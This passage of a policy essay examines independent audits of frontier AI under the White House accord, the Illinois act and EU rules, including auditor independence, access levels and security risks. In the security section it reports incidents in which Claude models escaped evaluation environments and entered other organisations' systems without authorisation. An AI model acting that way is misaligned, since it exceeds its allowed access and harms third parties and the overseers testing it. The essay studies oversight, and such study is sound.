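For now, the main federal instrument is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards.
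2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. On 3 December the companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX) agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, reports that they are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that date.

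Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet its own deadline by signing a contract. The auditor's job is also unclear. The accord says the auditor will assess the company's controls, but the December statement says it will monitor the safety of the models. Checking controls might require only a few interviews and some logs, whereas monitoring models would require continuous access to them.

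Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then be hired to judge them. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these points undefined. Illinois at least bans financial interests and requires technical expertise.

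### Who chooses, who pays and who sees the result

| Instrument | Binding? | Who chooses and pays the evaluator | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | The Commission | The Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Only a way for signatories to show compliance | The developer | The AI Office, through the developer's own report |
| Illinois act | Yes, with audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer; the state and the public get a redacted copy |
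| White House accord | No | The developer | A committee of the developer's board |
| SAFE AI Act | No, a discussion draft | The government | Not settled until there is a final text |

Only one instrument in force prevents the developer from choosing the evaluator, and the Commission can use it only in the circumstances listed in Article 92. The other instruments will probably produce far more audits. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board, so a company could keep even the worst findings from the public.

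A developer can comply with the Illinois act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state agency has designated as equivalent. The federal document must require independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's own. The accord requires nothing, so it would not qualify in its present form. But it says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. If that led to a weak federal law, companies could ask Illinois to accept it as equivalent.

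### Standards for the audit itself

All these instruments leave the quality of the audit largely to auditors and developers. Two proposed standards would fill part of the gap.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, published in 2025, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. One of them is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. Because the required access depends on what is being evaluated, an evaluator checking for a hidden objective could ask for more access than one who is counting refusals. But AEF-1 does not say which kind of access each question needs, so evaluators and developers still have to negotiate it. Its main benefit may be to give them a starting point for each contract.

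The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose apply to whole audits and are easy to confuse with the three Access Levels (ALs). An evaluator could have AL3 access to one model, including its weights, and still not reach AAL-2, which also requires evidence about how the company makes decisions. Brundage and colleagues want all frontier developers to start with AAL-1 audits and think the leading ones should soon move to AAL-2.

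Neither the Illinois act nor the accord specifies an AAL. An Illinois audit might meet some AAL-2 requirements, such as reviewing internal controls, without the model access that even AAL-1 includes. If the audit report stated the level and listed any of its requirements that the audit had not met, readers would not mistake a review of documents for a full investigation.

Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the US. The AI body would be a non-profit whose standards need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They would require standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

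### The security objection

Laws like these would require developers to give more outsiders access to their most sensitive systems. Developers cannot recall stolen model weights, and whoever has them can remove the safeguards. Foreign intelligence services that find a developer's defences too strong could target its auditors instead, and a small non-profit is unlikely to have comparable security. If each developer has several auditors, and each auditor works for several developers, one careless auditor could expose much of the industry.

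Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators sometimes need versions of a model that refuse nothing. A malicious evaluator could use such a version to plan a cyberattack. Testing can also go wrong without malice. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents. An auditor who runs a powerful model without safeguards therefore has to contain it as well as protect it from theft.

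Hurel and colleagues give the most systematic account of these dangers. They held three workshops between October and December 2025, consulted 39 experts in all and sorted the risks into seven categories. The table pairs each category with a safeguard. Most of the safeguards come from Charnock and colleagues, who found them in use in other industries.

| Risk | How it could happen | Possible safeguard |
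|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights | Analysis through a controlled connection or on site |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone uses outputs or internal data to rebuild the model's abilities | Limits on bulk queries, with a record of every one |
| Model manipulation | Someone tampers with the weights or training data | Changes only to an isolated copy |
| Safety bypass | A way past the safeguards leaks from the audit | Secure storage for findings and a short delay before publication |
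| Accidental exposure | An evaluator mislays a file or sends it to the wrong person | Rooms where people read documents but cannot take them away |
| Credential compromise | Someone steals an evaluator's login | Devices from the developer, and access only to what the task needs |
| Access persistence | An account still works after the audit | Temporary accounts that switch themselves off |

The study rates the severity of each risk for different kinds of access, but the ratings are indicative and based on expert judgement, not a count of actual thefts by evaluators. Google supported the work and would have to grant the access, which is a reason for some caution. However, Hurel and colleagues say that vague fears about security hold back useful evaluations, and they want developers and evaluators to agree on controls. They excluded access by government regulators, so their ratings do not directly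 apply to Article 92.

The safeguards are a good reply to most of the objection. An auditor who works in a guarded room on the developer's own machines is in much the same position as an employee, and developers already trust many employees with sensitive systems. Graded access also helps, because an auditor who needs only output probabilities gets no access to the weights. The objection is much weaker for outside-the-box access. Board minutes and test records may be confidential, but reading them does not let anyone copy the model.

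Some of the more ambitious technical solutions are not ready. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that let people analyse data without seeing all of it, still require every party to be online at once. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient before they work reliably at the scale of frontier models. Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share, but then someone has to check that the summary omits nothing important.

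Security measures can also weaken an audit. The Illinois text allows a developer to stop an auditor from copying or keeping documents. If the developer later disputes a finding, the auditor may have no evidence to support it. A sensible compromise would be to seal a copy of the auditor's notes and evidence and leave it with a regulator or a court-approved custodian, who would open it only in a dispute. The material would leave the developer's premises once, under guard, and the developer could not secretly alter it.

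### Audits that protect the company

A poor audit can be worse for the public than none, because people may trust a company more after reading that it passed. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Desai describes how this might happen without any dishonesty. A developer hires an evaluator for a narrow task, the evaluator does it properly and reports good results, and customers take the report as an endorsement of the whole system. After an accident, the developer might also cite the report as evidence that it had taken reasonable care.

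Supporters of audits often answer that auditors have reputations to lose. The Transparency Coalition compares them to accounting firms and cites Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after the fraud came out. But fear for its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts, and the bad audit came to light because Enron ran out of money. If an auditor wrongly reports that an AI model has no dangerous abilities, nobody may find out for years, or until someone uses them.

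An AI auditor may therefore have more reason to fear losing a client than being wrong. Illinois forbids developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the audit's result, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Illinois already has part of such a system. According to Levi and colleagues, its agency may charge each large frontier developer a proportionate fee to cover the cost of running the law. The legislature could let the agency assign an auditor to each developer and pay for the audits from the same fees. Developers would still pay and could object to an auditor with a conflict of interest, but auditors would not risk losing next year's contract by reporting problems.
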